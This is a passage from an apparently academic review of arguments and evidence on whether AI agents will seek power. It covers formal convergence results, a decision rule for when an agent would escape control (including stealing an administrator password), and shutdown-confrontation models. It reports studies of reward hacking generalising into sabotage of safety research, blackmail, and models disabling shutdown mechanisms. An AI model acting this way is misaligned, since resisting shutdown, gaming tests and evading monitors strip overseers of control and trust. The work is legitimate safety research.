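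These biases can conflict. Suppose an agent can stay safe, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. With a limit of ten rounds, there are eleven plans, and ten of them begin by playing. An agent equally likely to adopt any plan would probably play, although an agent that plays all ten rounds has only a 16% chance of surviving. Gallow uses the game to show that a bias towards having more choices is not a bias towards staying alive. But the plans that begin by playing also leave more to chance than the safe plan, which counts against them. When a reader asked about plans that gather power early, Gallow replied that such plans are more numerous but less predictable, and had no idea which bias would be stronger.

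### Why Gallow does not expect catastrophe by default

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggested that existential catastrophe might be the "default outcome" of building a superintelligent machine. Gallow argues that the three biases support this claim weakly at best.

A bias can make an act more likely than the alternatives without making it likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either. Similarly, even if a random agent were somewhat more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, it might well do neither.

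It is also unclear whether the biases favour exterminating people. A world without people might be more predictable, but a plan to get rid of them depends on how they respond, which is hard to foresee. An agent that wants to keep its desires has a reason to stop people from changing them, but the same people may be useful for satisfying those desires. A world without people might also offer fewer choices. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sympathise with a related point about how strongly an agent wants power. A state that seeks power need not obliterate its competitors, since it may place at least a modest value on the welfare of their people.

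These arguments are stronger against predictions of extinction than against predictions of power-seeking in general. An agent that quietly gathered computing power and resisted retraining would be a serious problem even if it had no wish to harm anyone. Gallow's case against predicting power-seeking relies mainly on the result that random desires are equally likely to favour either of two plans.

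### Whole plans or first steps

Gallow posted an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?* (2023), on the AI Alignment Forum, where Jeremy Gillen objected that the result about pairs of plans does not address instrumental convergence. In his example, one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. A random agent may be equally likely to prefer either. But nearly all the plans that are best for some goal could still begin with improving technology, and this shared first step is what people mean by instrumental convergence.

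A small example shows that both claims can be true together. An agent controls a pointer on a dial with 100 positions and has five moves. On the first move, it can stay put, turn the pointer one position left or right, or improve its motor. On each of the other four, it can stay put or turn the pointer left or right, by one position with the old motor or ten with the improved one. The agent has a favourite position, equally likely to be anywhere on the dial, and wants the pointer to end as close to it as possible.

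By symmetry, the agent is equally likely to prefer any of the 100 final positions. Improving the motor is still the best first move for 85 of those preferences. The old motor can move the pointer at most five positions from its start, so the agent does better with the new one whenever the position it prefers is at least eight away from the start.

The example also shows that Gillen's reply depends on assumptions about what the agent values. The bias towards the improved motor appears because the dial agent cares where the pointer ends up and values neighbouring positions similarly. Each of the four first moves can be followed by 81 sequences of later moves, giving 324 histories. If the agent's values for these histories were independent draws from the same distribution, as Gallow's assumptions allow, the improved motor would be the best first move only a quarter of the time, the same as each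 of the other three.

Several readers of *Instrumental Convergence?* objected to Gallow's independence assumption, arguing that an agent will tend to value similar worlds similarly. They seem right. An agent that wants a clean kitchen will like almost any history in which the kitchen gets clean. Gallow had reason to allow for agents that care about their own actions, but the independence assumption goes much further, because it treats two histories that differ in one trivial detail as if they had nothing in common.

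One reader went further and called the whole idea of a randomly selected goal arbitrary. This reader argued that only the distribution produced by actual training matters, and that it is far from obvious that training produces mostly dangerous goals. Gallow had told another reader that he meant the even spread as the most charitable reading of the convergence thesis, and that anyone who prefers a different distribution should say which. That is a fair demand of people who claim that most goals lead to power-seeking. But because Gallow's results and the claims they target rely on that even spread, we can learn little from either about agents whose goals come from training.

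### Power as a range of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney lets a random agent's utility function come from any distribution that meets three conditions. Swapping utilities between outcomes must not change how likely an assignment is. Every possible range of utilities must have some chance of occurring. And the agent must almost certainly prefer some outcomes to others. If an agent likes two options equally, it picks one at random.

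An agent's power in a given situation depends on the set of lotteries it can bring about from there. The set includes mixtures, because an agent can always toss a coin to decide between two strategies. One situation gives more power than another if its set is larger, and Tarsney defines "larger" in four ways. The definitions differ in how reliably a random agent will choose the more powerful of two situations:

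| Version of "more power" | What it requires | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery available in the poorer situation is available in the richer, and so are others | Chooses the richer more than half the time |
| Interiority | The richer set extends beyond the poorer one in every direction | Almost certainly chooses the richer |
| Permuted inclusion | As for inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes of the poorer set | Chooses the richer at least half the time |
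| Permuted interiority | As for interiority, after relabelling the outcomes of the poorer set | Chooses the richer more than half the time |

Tarsney calls a kind of power weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose more of it as less, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose more than less, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses more with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution that meets the three conditions.

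In the proof for inclusion, the richer situation can't be worse, because it contains everything the poorer one does. It is also strictly better for some agents, because a theorem from geometry guarantees that, for any lottery outside the poorer set, some utility function ranks it above everything in the set. Small changes to that function don't alter the ranking, so a random agent has some chance of having such a function. Those agents choose the richer situation, and the rest choose it at least half the time. For example, suppose one path leads to a fixed outcome and the other to a choice between that outcome and a new one. Ignoring agents that like both outcomes equally, half of all random agents prefer the new outcome and take the richer path. The other half don't mind which path they take and choose each half the time, so agents choose the richer path three quarters of the time overall.

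When the poorer set of lotteries lies in the interior of the richer set, ties occur only if the agent is indifferent among all the outcomes. Whichever lottery the agent likes best in the poorer set, the richer set contains others on every side of it, so the agent can do strictly better by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. Suppose one path gives each of three outcomes a 1/3 chance, and the other lets the agent raise any one of them to 1/2 and lower the other two to 1/4. Every agent that isn't indifferent among the three outcomes prefers the second path.

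These two versions apply only when the situation with more options includes everything available in the other. Permuted inclusion drops that requirement and compares how much the agent can bring about, regardless of which outcomes are involved. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how probable those utilities are, so a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a copy of it with the outcomes relabelled. Adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive.

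But adding options to a path may not lead more agents to choose it. In Tarsney's example, going up leads to a lottery that gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into one of the lower two, so the lower path has a counterpart to the upper lottery plus an extra one. But the extra lottery is better only for agents that prefer the second outcome to the first, and they would have gone down without it. The agents therefore still split evenly between the two paths.

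Permuted interiority rules out such cases. Some agents slightly prefer the poorer set to its relabelled copy. The richer set extends beyond the copy in every direction, so it contains something these agents prefer to anything in the poorer set. They therefore switch to the richer set, which breaks the tie. Others still prefer the poorer set because it may give a high probability to the outcome they care about most.

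The dial example shows a weakness in the relabelled versions. Nine final positions are reachable after each of the four first moves, so the moves give equal power under permuted inclusion, even though improving the motor is best for 85 of the 100 favourites. Tarsney drops Gallow's assumption of independence but still requires that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes make no difference, which rules out agents that tend to value neighbouring outcomes similarly. The results for inclusion and interiority don't rely on that requirement.

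### What the definitions cover

Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends without incurring costs, it is certainly useful, but so is the ability to dance the Macarena without incurring costs. Tarsney grants that the proofs for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but points out that they have consequences for behaviour. Every agent with preferences would run at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach a situation that is richer in the sense of interiority, and some agents would do so even if it is richer only in the sense of inclusion.

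The definitions also cover several items on Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. If the agent is destroyed, only one lottery is possible. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power in the sense of inclusion, and usually more. Free information does too, because the agent can always ignore it. Money, energy and computing time come closer to interiority because they help with almost any goal, though Tarsney admits that treating them as useful for every goal is a considerable idealisation.

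Real choices seldom fit either definition exactly, because most choices close off something that the alternative leaves open. For example, an agent that spends a week earning money can't spend that week on its original task, and an agent that survives may be unable to reproduce exactly what would have happened without it.

### Options that cannot be ranked

Tarsney proves that no single measure of power can predict, for every pair of situations, which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

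Suppose an agent has two options that affect the probabilities of three outcomes. With the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. With the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving the other two at 1/5 each.

An easily pleased agent gives two outcomes a utility of 1 and the third a utility of 0. If it removes the bad outcome, its expected utility is 1. If it instead makes one of the good outcomes more likely, its expected utility is 3/5 + 1/5 = 4/5, so it chooses removal.

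A hard-to-please agent gives one outcome a utility of 1 and the other two a utility of 0. Removing a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1/2, but raising the probability of the good one gives it 3/5, so it makes the opposite choice.

A distribution can meet Tarsney's conditions and still make nearly all agents easily pleased, or nearly all hard to please. So whichever option a measure ranked higher, some permissible distribution would make most agents choose the other. One natural measure, which Tarsney considers, is the highest probability the agent can give a set of outcomes, averaged over all such sets. It is about 0.69 for removal and 0.65 for raising, but it would mispredict hard-to-please agents every time.

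We can make a prediction if we know more about the distribution of utilities. Suppose the best outcome is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one *m*. Removal has an expected utility of (1 + *m*)/2 and raising has 3/5 + *m*/5, so the agent prefers removal whenever *m* is above 1/3. If the three utilities were drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, two thirds of agents would choose removal. This result depends on the assumed distribution, so we would need evidence about how an AI system acquired its goals before relying on that figure.

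### When the prize is close to absolute power

The ranking problem shrinks when an agent has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can bring about the outcome it wants most, so no other situation is better for it. Both the easily pleased and the hard-to-please agent would accept absolute power in place of either option in the example.

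Almost the same is true of near-absolute power. Suppose an agent could bring about any outcome it chose with 99% probability. On a scale where its best outcome is worth 1 and its worst 0, this power would be worth at least 0.99 to the agent, whatever its goals. The agent would turn it down only for something worth more.

Tarsney thinks that convergence is more predictive for AI systems that could realistically come to control almost everything. Even such a system might not seek power if its prospects were already excellent or if it would have to risk or give up too much. In a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power, seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent might want, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is convergent may then be little help in predicting what an agent will do. Tarsney's argument thus depends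 heavily on how far ahead of everyone else a system could get, which decision theory can't settle.

### Aversion to power

Tarsney's agents judge options only by their outcomes, but an agent might also dislike power-seeking itself. Thorstad gives the human example of refusing to rob a bank even with no risk of being caught. The money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

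If agents can be averse to power for its own sake, and that aversion can be arbitrarily strong, no form of power is absolutely convergent, because we can never be certain that an agent will take the more powerful option. Tarsney suspects that the weaker results would still hold. If we know nothing about an agent, it is as likely to be drawn to power for its own sake as to be repelled by it. These two possibilities should roughly cancel out, so the usefulness of power would still make the agent more likely to choose it.

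That reasoning works only while we are ignorant of the agent's goals. Developers who train a system to respect limits are trying to give it an aversion to breaking them, and if they succeed, aversion will be much more likely than attraction. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of future AI systems will be close to random, and leaves open that the systems may be predictably disinclined to seek power. Thorstad concludes more broadly from Gallow's work that nobody can show, without substantial assumptions about what agents are like and how they learned, that they will seek power in a harmful way.

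### Whether one agent's gain is another's loss

An agent could gain power in Tarsney's sense without taking any from people. Suppose some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each friend can bring about any possible order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once.

They can share it only because they are willing to defer. If two of them wanted different toppings and neither would give way, one could be sure of getting their preferred pizza only if the other couldn't prevent it. Tarsney thinks it plausible that power is at least partly rivalrous in such conditions, so that an agent seeking power would also tend to disempower others, but leaves the formal question open.

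*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos, 2021) describes a project, mentored by Turner, to extend the formal definition of power to games with several players. According to *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, the project proved that power is scarce in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so one can gain only if another loses. For games in which all players receive the same payoff, it reached a partial result that power is not scarce. Most dealings between people and AI systems would fall between these two cases, since their interests overlap only partly.

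Differences in strength also affect how much influence each agent keeps. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a simulation of two agents connected by a tendon, each acting to maximise its influence over its own angle. When one was much stronger, it tended to reach an upright position and hold it, and its pull on the tendon constrained the weaker one. Agents of similar strength reached the upright position together and both kept a high level of influence, though generally less than a dominant agent had. The experimenters built these agents to seek influence, so the simulation is no evidence that other agents would, but it does show a strong agent restricting a weaker one without having any goal that concerns the weaker agent.

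An AI system can also reduce someone's power while seeking none for itself. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant whose actions can increase its user's power at a bystander's expense. Even if the assistant favours such actions, the bystander may not be worse off overall, because gains from the assistant's other behaviour can offset the loss.

Measuring what people lose also avoids having to choose a distribution over goals. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies a person advised by an AI system, taking that person's actual goals as given. It measures disempowerment as the gap between what the person could have attained at the start and what they actually attain.

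## When an agent would choose to seek power

Power can be useful to an agent that never tries to get it. Thorstad therefore separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

1. Power would help agents that have many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

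Each claim is stronger than the one before, and the argument for catastrophe needs the last one.

Money illustrates how much these claims differ. Thorstad has many uses for money and works for a salary but, as in the earlier example, would not rob a bank to get more. Almost nobody seeks permanent control over humanity, and Thorstad suggests that this is partly because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling the world, not only because they expect to fail. Similarly, an AI system might have many uses for more computing time and still refuse to steal it.

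In the second essay of the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith lists conditions under which an AI system would "go rogue", meaning that it seeks power in ways nobody intended. The conditions concern what the agent can do, what it cares about, and whether seeking power is its best option overall. Carlsmith also concedes that some of his earlier work left instrumental convergence too vague.

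### Abilities and motives

The agent must be able to make plans, and its planning must drive what it does. A language model, for example, can write a decent business plan without choosing its words by comparing the predicted consequences of different options. The agent must also stick to its plan. Finally, it must consider a plan that involves seeking power, so it has to know enough about the world to see how it could get power and what it could do with it.

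An agent might fail to consider a plan to seek power for very different reasons. Most employees never think of embezzling from their company, and would reject the idea at once if they did. A sociopath who feels no guilt may never have thought of robbing an elderly neighbour, but would do it if the idea came up. Carlsmith worries more about relying on the sociopath's kind of omission, because with a superintelligent system it means counting on the system to keep making a mistake by its own standards.

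To have a motive for seeking power, an agent must care at least a little about what happens in the world, over a long enough period to acquire power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a piece of code might benefit in principle from breaking into extra computers, but it doesn't have the time. Power could also become a final goal if training kept rewarding an agent for gaining it. Carlsmith considers this a real possibility but sets it aside because it depends on how training shapes motives, not on power being useful for most goals.

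Developers are likely to build agents that meet most of these conditions, because the same qualities make an agent good at its job. In 2025 Carlsmith thought that existing agents already met many of the conditions, at least weakly. The time horizon is harder to judge. Few customers need a system that maximises income over the entire future, and many jobs are too short for large-scale power to be useful. But an agent told to help a company grow over the next five years does have time to gain power and use it. A long horizon can also arise by accident, for instance if a system that learns to be harmless also comes to care about preventing harm in the distant future.

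Some useful work, such as looking for backdoors in a program or judging whether another system's proposed action is suspicious, does not require an agent that cares much about what happens next month.

### Weighing the attempt

An agent that meets all these conditions still has to prefer seeking power to its best alternative. Carlsmith compares the agent to an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million. But she would have to lie and steal, and then live abroad under a false name. She might also get caught, and she may like the job she has.

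Carlsmith does not write this comparison as a formula, or assume that AI systems calculate expected utilities exactly. For an agent that comes close to doing so, it can be approximated by a simple rule. The agent seeks power if

p·S + (1 − p)·F − C > B

| Symbol | Meaning | For the employee | What developers could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance of success | About 50% | Improve security and monitoring |
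| S | Value of success | $10 million and life on the run | Limit what a successful attempt would gain, or train the agent to have more modest aims |
| F | Value of failure | Possibly prison | Make failure less attractive |
| C | Reluctance about the means | Her dislike of lying and stealing | Train stronger scruples |
| B | Value of the best permitted option | Keeping her job | Give the agent better permitted options |

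Suppose that S = 1, F = 0 and C = 0.1. These numbers, like the others used with the rule below, are illustrative. The attempt is then worth p − 0.1. If B is 0.6, the agent needs a chance of success above 0.7. If B is 0.9, it would not make the attempt even if success were certain. If failure is worth −1 instead of 0, the threshold for the agent with B = 0.6 rises from 0.7 to 0.85. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank even without any risk corresponds to a large C. With B = 0.6, any C of 0.4 or more rules out the attempt.

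The value of success depends on the kind of power available. An earlier version of the essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, gives the example of a kingdom. You might gladly accept a peaceful and flourishing one, but not want it if you could take it only by reducing it to a nuclear wasteland. B includes everything the agent would have to give up. Suppose you want to spend the week with your family and make one paperclip. A month-long campaign to conquer the world would let you check the paperclip again and again, but you would lose that week.

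Tarsney, in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, says it would be most interesting to know how often a random agent would seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. In a toy calculation using the rule, if agents differ only in B, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, 40% of them try to seek power at p = 0.5 and 80% do so at p = 0.9. Tarsney points out that it is difficult to justify any particular assumption about how agents' values are distributed.

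Carlsmith uses the term motivation control for shaping what an agent wants, and option control for shaping what it is able to do. Much writing on AI safety looks either for a system that people could trust with unlimited power or for restrictions that would hold against a system with the worst possible motives. Societies usually prevent crime with less extreme versions of both, such as locking doors and teaching children that stealing is wrong. Each kind of control can make up for weaknesses in the other. If an agent with B = 0.6 has a 75% chance of success, it makes the attempt when C is 0.1 but not when C is 0.2. Developers who can't lower its chances any further may still prevent the attempt by strengthening its scruples a little. Carlsmith urges great caution about making failure worse for the system, on both ethical and practical grounds.

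Under the rule, a large enough gain can outweigh an agent's reluctance. Some people would refuse to steal no matter how much they stood to gain, and an agent with an absolute prohibition of this kind would have an infinite C.

### How the threat of shutdown affects the choice

An agent's permitted options are worth less if people may switch it off at any time. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each step it runs and discounts later rewards by a factor γ. At each step, people shut it down with probability q. The agent can disable the off-switch, in which case it forgoes one step's reward and incurs a one-time penalty, but then runs forever with no risk of shutdown.

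An agent that never resists can expect a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − γ(1 − q)), which is about 50 if γ is 0.99 and q is 1%. An agent that disables the switch can expect γ/(1 − γ), which is 99, minus the penalty for confronting people. The agent therefore gains by confronting people if the penalty is less than about 49 steps' worth of reward. A less patient agent, with γ = 0.9, can expect about 9.2 by cooperating and at most 9 by confronting people, so it leaves the switch alone even if there is no penalty for disabling it.

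Saklakov assumes that a confrontation always succeeds, which leaves the most important term, the chance of success, out of the decision rule. Including it changes the result considerably. If a failed attempt left the patient agent with nothing, it would need a chance of success above 51%, even if fighting had no other downside. If the probability of people shutting it down were only 0.1% per step, it would need a chance above 92%. Making shutdown rarer thus gives a misaligned agent less reason to fight, but it also means people correct the agent less often.

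Saklakov argues that if the agent loses nothing by confronting people, and both sides know this, no peaceful arrangement is stable. People have reason to shut the agent down first, and a higher risk of shutdown gives the agent more reason to act before they do. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful. It assumes that the AI system is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than people, but argues that how the system treats them would still depend on its incentives. Economists have found cooperation in many settings where no authority could enforce it. In the decision rule, gains from cooperation raise B, but they protect people only while people can offer something the system could not get more easily by force.

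### How one gain can make the next worthwhile

Power that an agent already holds can raise its chance of getting more. If the agent with S = 1, F = 0, C = 0.1 and B = 0.6 has a 50% chance of escaping its developer's control, the attempt is worth 0.4. This is less than B, so the agent keeps to its permitted work. If an administrator's password raised its chance to 80%, the attempt would be worth 0.7, which is more than B, and the agent would try to escape.

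The agent can apply the same rule to taking the password. Suppose the attempt would succeed 95% of the time, failure is again worth 0, and the agent's slight reluctance subtracts 0.02. For an agent that doesn't look ahead, success would leave it with its permitted work, still worth 0.6. The attempt would be worth 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.02 = 0.55, which is less than 0.6, so the agent wouldn't make it. An agent that plans ahead values having the password at 0.7 because of what it could do next. It values the attempt at 0.95 × 0.7 − 0.02, or about 0.65, which is more than 0.6, so it goes ahead.

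This is one way to get from Thorstad's second claim to the third. An agent with little chance of gaining great power in one step might still gain it through a series of small gains, each of which improves the odds of the next. The series can also stop early, since people may notice and respond, and later steps may require worse acts, which raises C. The early steps are the easiest to deter. In the example, the agent would leave the password alone if a monitor caught one attempt in eight.

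Delegated power can have the same effect, and a monitor would have nothing to detect. If the developer had given the agent the password for ordinary work, the agent's chance of escape would already be 80%. But the password might also let the agent achieve more of what it wants within the rules. If that raised B from 0.6 to 0.75, the agent would have no reason to escape. So to predict whether extra power will tempt an agent to seek more, we also need to know how much it improves the agent's permitted options.

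### When success is almost certain

Classic arguments about superintelligence assume that takeover would be easy, which removes most of this weighing. Bostrom calls the necessary lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to achieve complete world domination. Carlsmith considers a slightly stronger version, in which the system can also choose among a very wide variety of methods. Such a system has little risk of failing and can pick a method it doesn't object to, so p is close to 1, C is close to 0, and the rule becomes S > B. The agent with B = 0.9, which would not attempt takeover when C was 0.1 however likely success was, now does so once its chance of success exceeds 0.9.

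Researchers disagree about whether an agent could always find a way around its scruples. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) imagine a system that has learned to value honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for profitable strategies will probably turn up some that are honest only by its own definition. Carlsmith is more optimistic, provided developers have good control over what the system is reluctant to do. They could then rule out lying, hacking, manipulation and anything people would object to at the time, which might block most routes to takeover. The disagreement is largely about how precisely training can instil such rules.

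Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent agent would have a decisive advantage if AI progress were extremely fast. But by then, slightly weaker AI systems would already have improved security and would be helping to monitor the agent, and other companies' systems might be almost as capable. Relying on some AI systems to restrain others is also risky, since the systems might cooperate against people or separately stop obeying them.

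### How training could supply the motives

The decision rule takes the agent's values as given. People often argue that these values will favour power-seeking because developers will probably deploy misaligned systems. Thorstad calls this the argument from misalignment and objects that slight misalignment is not enough. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to take over the world. For the argument to work, the agent must give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so highly that it would accept this harm to get it.

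Ngo and colleagues describe several ways training might produce such goals. Their main assumption is that a system is more likely to learn a goal if pursuing it reliably earns reward. Developers often base rewards on human judgements, which can be wrong. In one experiment, a simulated claw was supposed to learn to grab a ball, but it learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it looked to the human judges as if it were holding the ball. If people regularly reward answers that merely sound right, a system may learn to be as convincing as possible, whether or not its answers are true.

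Goals can also generalise wrongly when the rewards are correct, as happened in CoinRun. In another experiment, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes, and each box required a key. There were more boxes than keys during training, so collecting every key was always sensible. When the experimenters supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use. Ngo and colleagues suggest that something similar could happen with resources. Many real tasks require money, tools or computing time, so training would repeatedly reward an agent for acquiring them, and it might learn to seek them even when its task doesn't require them.

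It is hard to prevent this by penalising power-seeking whenever it appears, because gaining power often helps an agent produce good work, and trainers reward good work. For example, a programming agent might give itself wider permissions and finish early. A reviewer who checks only the finished program will give it a high score. If other reviewers notice the wider permissions and penalise them, the agent may learn to take them only where nobody looks.

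Training might also give an agent goals that extend over longer periods than its training tasks did. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, to follow instructions in English, and it then followed them in French too. Ngo and colleagues think that goals might carry over in the same way to longer and more ambitious tasks. An agent with a long-term goal could then keep training from correcting that goal. An agent that has an unwanted goal and cares only about the present would act on it during training and get a low reward, and training would then change the goal. An agent that has the same goal but plans further ahead could behave well until training ends, because high rewards would keep its goal intact and make people more willing to deploy it.

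### Whether learned cheating spreads

When Ngo and colleagues first made these arguments, they had little evidence from language models to test them against. Since then, researchers have studied reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by exploiting a flaw in how developers measure success. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), recent evidence suggests this behaviour generalises readily.

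These flaws in training environments remain common. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a training report, describes 305 fixes to 114 collections of environment code during a single run, even though the developers had audited the environments before training. Some coding tasks came with the correct solution in the project's history. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), another training report, describes an agent that was supposed to repair a bug from a written description but instead installed a newer release of the program and read the corrected code. The model's developers used another agent to search the training environments for such loopholes, and closed them until it could find no more.

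An agent gains little power by looking up an answer. The larger worry is that being rewarded for cheating teaches it something more general. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their trainers' aims. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) replicated the basic effect with Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available language model. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so correct programs would fail. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran.

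They then tested the model in unrelated situations. In one, it works for a trading firm whose board will expand the AI trading programme if one more human manager breaks the rules, and it can fabricate a violation. In another, it has information it could use for blackmail to stop a company from installing a monitor that detects misaligned AI systems. An automated auditor also tested it in a broad set of other scenarios. Average misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Models trained on a version of the problems without the loopholes were less misaligned than models that learned to cheat.

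*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family. As the model learned to cheat on programming tests, it also became more deceptive about its tool use and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both tendencies declined in a comparison model that did not learn to cheat.

A sentence in the instructions can prevent much of the spread. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", it still learned to cheat, but it ended up about as well behaved elsewhere as models that had never cheated. They report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues (2026), found no measurable benefit from such instructions, so they may not work for every model. Where they do work, the harm seems to come less from the cheating itself than from what the model learns by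 doing something it associates with bad behaviour.

Reinforcement learning does not always push a model toward seeking power. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, as its developers trained it on problems with checkable answers. Another AI model judged whether each version's answers to 76 scenarios showed reasoning aimed at things like evading shutdown or hiding unwanted behaviour. The share of answers that did was 25% before preference training and reinforcement learning, rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning, and fell to 12% by the end. The share also ended lower than it began for a larger model in the same family.

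The peak is uncertain because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers at that point, compared with 88% at the end. The scenarios also tested only what the model wrote, not what it would do with real tools. Even so, the decline counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. Together with the runs on problems without loopholes, it suggests that this inclination depends heavily on what the training rewards.

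### Understanding a goal and sharing it

Thorstad doubts that flawed training would produce goals extreme enough to cause a catastrophe. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, gives tumours to everyone on Earth so that it can run more trials. Thorstad thinks this is plausible only for a system that has to receive its goals as crude formulas. Language models are trained on text about nearly every area of human life and can interpret what people mean. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone if it were a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Thorstad also expects that as systems train in more varied situations, their goals will go wrong less often and less badly.

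Ngo and colleagues reply that a system can understand what its developers want without wanting it too. During training, an algorithm adjusts the system towards whatever earns more reward. The system doesn't choose its goals, so training can favour one that it knows its developers never intended. A system that understands people better could also be better at telling which kinds of cheating they will miss.

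The experiments give some support to each side. To prepare a model in advance, Jose and Stastny also trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model adopted this view, applied it to related questions and defended it in debate. But after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36. So a model's stated views, even when they hold up under questioning, can be a poor guide to how later training will change it, which weakens the evidence from Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. But the effect of the added instruction suggests that a model's understanding of its situation does influence which motives it acquires.

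Thorstad can also point out that the misbehaviour was small in scale. Framing a colleague to gain influence, or blackmailing someone to avoid a monitor, is closer to robbing a bank than to disempowering humanity. The models also did these things in invented scenarios, after training that had rewarded them for cheating. But an agent could take the first step in a series of gains like the one with the password without wanting control of the world. It would only need weak enough scruples and a good enough chance of getting away with it.

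## How often current models take power they were not given

For *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) searched the literature and interviewed six AI researchers, and found no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system in the real world. The only evidence came from demonstrations in toy environments and from experiments in which language models answered questions as if they wanted to gain resources or avoid shutdown. Those answers are weak evidence, since a model may give them only because its training data contains similar text. Hadshar found much stronger evidence for specification gaming, which is closely related to reward hacking.

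One researcher interviewed suspected that the AI systems of the time did not pursue goals consistently enough to seek power. Companies now run language models as agents that type commands, edit files and manage budgets, so researchers can give a model the chance to take extra access and watch whether it does.

### Ability and choice

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how often it does it. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that models in earlier experiments disabled oversight and acquired resources only after researchers had prompted or equipped them to do so. Those experiments show that models are capable of this behavior, but not what the same models would do in an ordinary job with rules to follow and a permitted way to complete it.

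A test of propensity also has to rule out more ordinary explanations. A model that gets more privileges because its instructions told it to is only obeying. If the scenario resembles a corporate thriller, with a compromised executive and an hour until the model is deleted, the model may be role-playing and writing what it thinks comes next in the story. A model that uses the wrong account may have misunderstood the rules and thought it was allowed to.

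The better recent tests therefore use routine office or technical work, never suggest the unauthorised shortcut, and put the rules where the model will find them. They also change one feature of the situation at a time to see which ones affect the behaviour. Good behaviour needs checking too, because leaving a stray password alone shows restraint only if the model noticed it.

### Shutdown resistance and unclear orders

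In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested whether models would allow themselves to be shut down. It had them work through simple maths problems by running a command that fetched each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the machine down. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on with the problems.

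In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade then tried firmer instructions, ranging from a polite request to allow the shutdown to an order stating that this takes priority "over literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the resistance but did not end it in OpenAI's models. The published version, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, and resistance varied widely among them. Oddly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

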